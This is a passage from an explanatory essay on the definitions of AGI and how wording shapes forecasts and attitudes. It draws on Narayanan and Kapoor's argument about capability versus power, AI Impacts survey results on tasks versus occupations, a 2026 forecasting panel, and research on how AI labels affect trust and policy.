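Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI has so many definitions because people care about its expected effects but have to define it by the properties of a system, which are only weakly linked to those effects. New technologies such as electricity took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people grant it. They criticise Amodei's definition of powerful AI for mixing the two, since proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing people depend on what the system's owners permit.

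Events since then support part of their argument. They predicted that no one would be able to act on a company's declaration of AGI, and the statements by Brockman and Huang gave businesses and regulators nothing specific to do. A declaration would once have had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, but the two companies had removed those from their agreement in April.

The claim that there will be no sudden effects looks weaker, because AI solved a run of problems in 2026 that changed mathematics within months. Mathematics is unusual in that a proof is useful as soon as somebody has checked it, without new products or retrained staff. Cybercrime may be similar, since an attacker doesn't need institutional approval or a reorganised workforce. The argument from slow adoption applies much better to medicine and manufacturing than to work that a few people can do alone with a computer.

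Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow for one such exception, which is AI that rapidly improves itself. They doubt this will happen, but they accept that they could be wrong and recommend early warning systems. They argue that AGI would be a bad warning sign, because a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition. That supports having several thresholds, each for a particular effect, rather than none, which is close to Toner's advice to name a specific milestone.

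In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the field should stop organising itself around AGI as a goal. One of the definitions they collect requires an AI to outperform the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills, which many people would call superintelligence.

### Wording changes forecasts and attitudes

A survey of AI researchers suggests that the choice of words makes a very large difference to what people believe. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that machines without human help could do every *task* better and more cheaply than workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines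 could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

| Question | Even chance by, 2022 survey | Even chance by, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the dates for tasks and for occupations were 69 years apart. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should, if anything, be the earlier one.

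The wording may not explain the whole gap. People who answered the question about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs would be to automate. But the survey assigned people to the two groups at random, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the gap. Quoting only one of the two dates as "when experts expect human-level AI" would have misrepresented what researchers believed.

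The researchers who made these forecasts might give very different dates today. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports on a panel questioned that April and May about when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction.

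The 2026 result can't be compared directly with the 2023 survey's answer of 2047 for every task, so it doesn't show that expectations have barely moved. The 2026 question left out mostly physical jobs, which makes the milestone easier, but set a high professional standard. It also excluded the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never, which makes the median earlier. Because the surveys asked different people different questions, nobody can tell how much of any change in the answers comes from progress in AI.

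Labels also affect non-experts. In experiments with 397 and 622 participants, published in 2022, the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues described automated decision-making systems with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term changed how complex participants thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The experiments did not compare "AGI" with "powerful AI" or "frontier AI", so they can't show whether the companies' new names have made the public less worried.

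Officials may be open to similar effects. Maas cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to prefer definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers more often use definitions that compare it with people. Krafft and colleagues suggest this may lead policymakers to concentrate on future threats. Courts can also change a term's meaning, because judges in many countries give undefined terms in a law their ordinary meaning. A law that used "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" without defining it might then apply to systems that the specialists who coined the term never had in mind.
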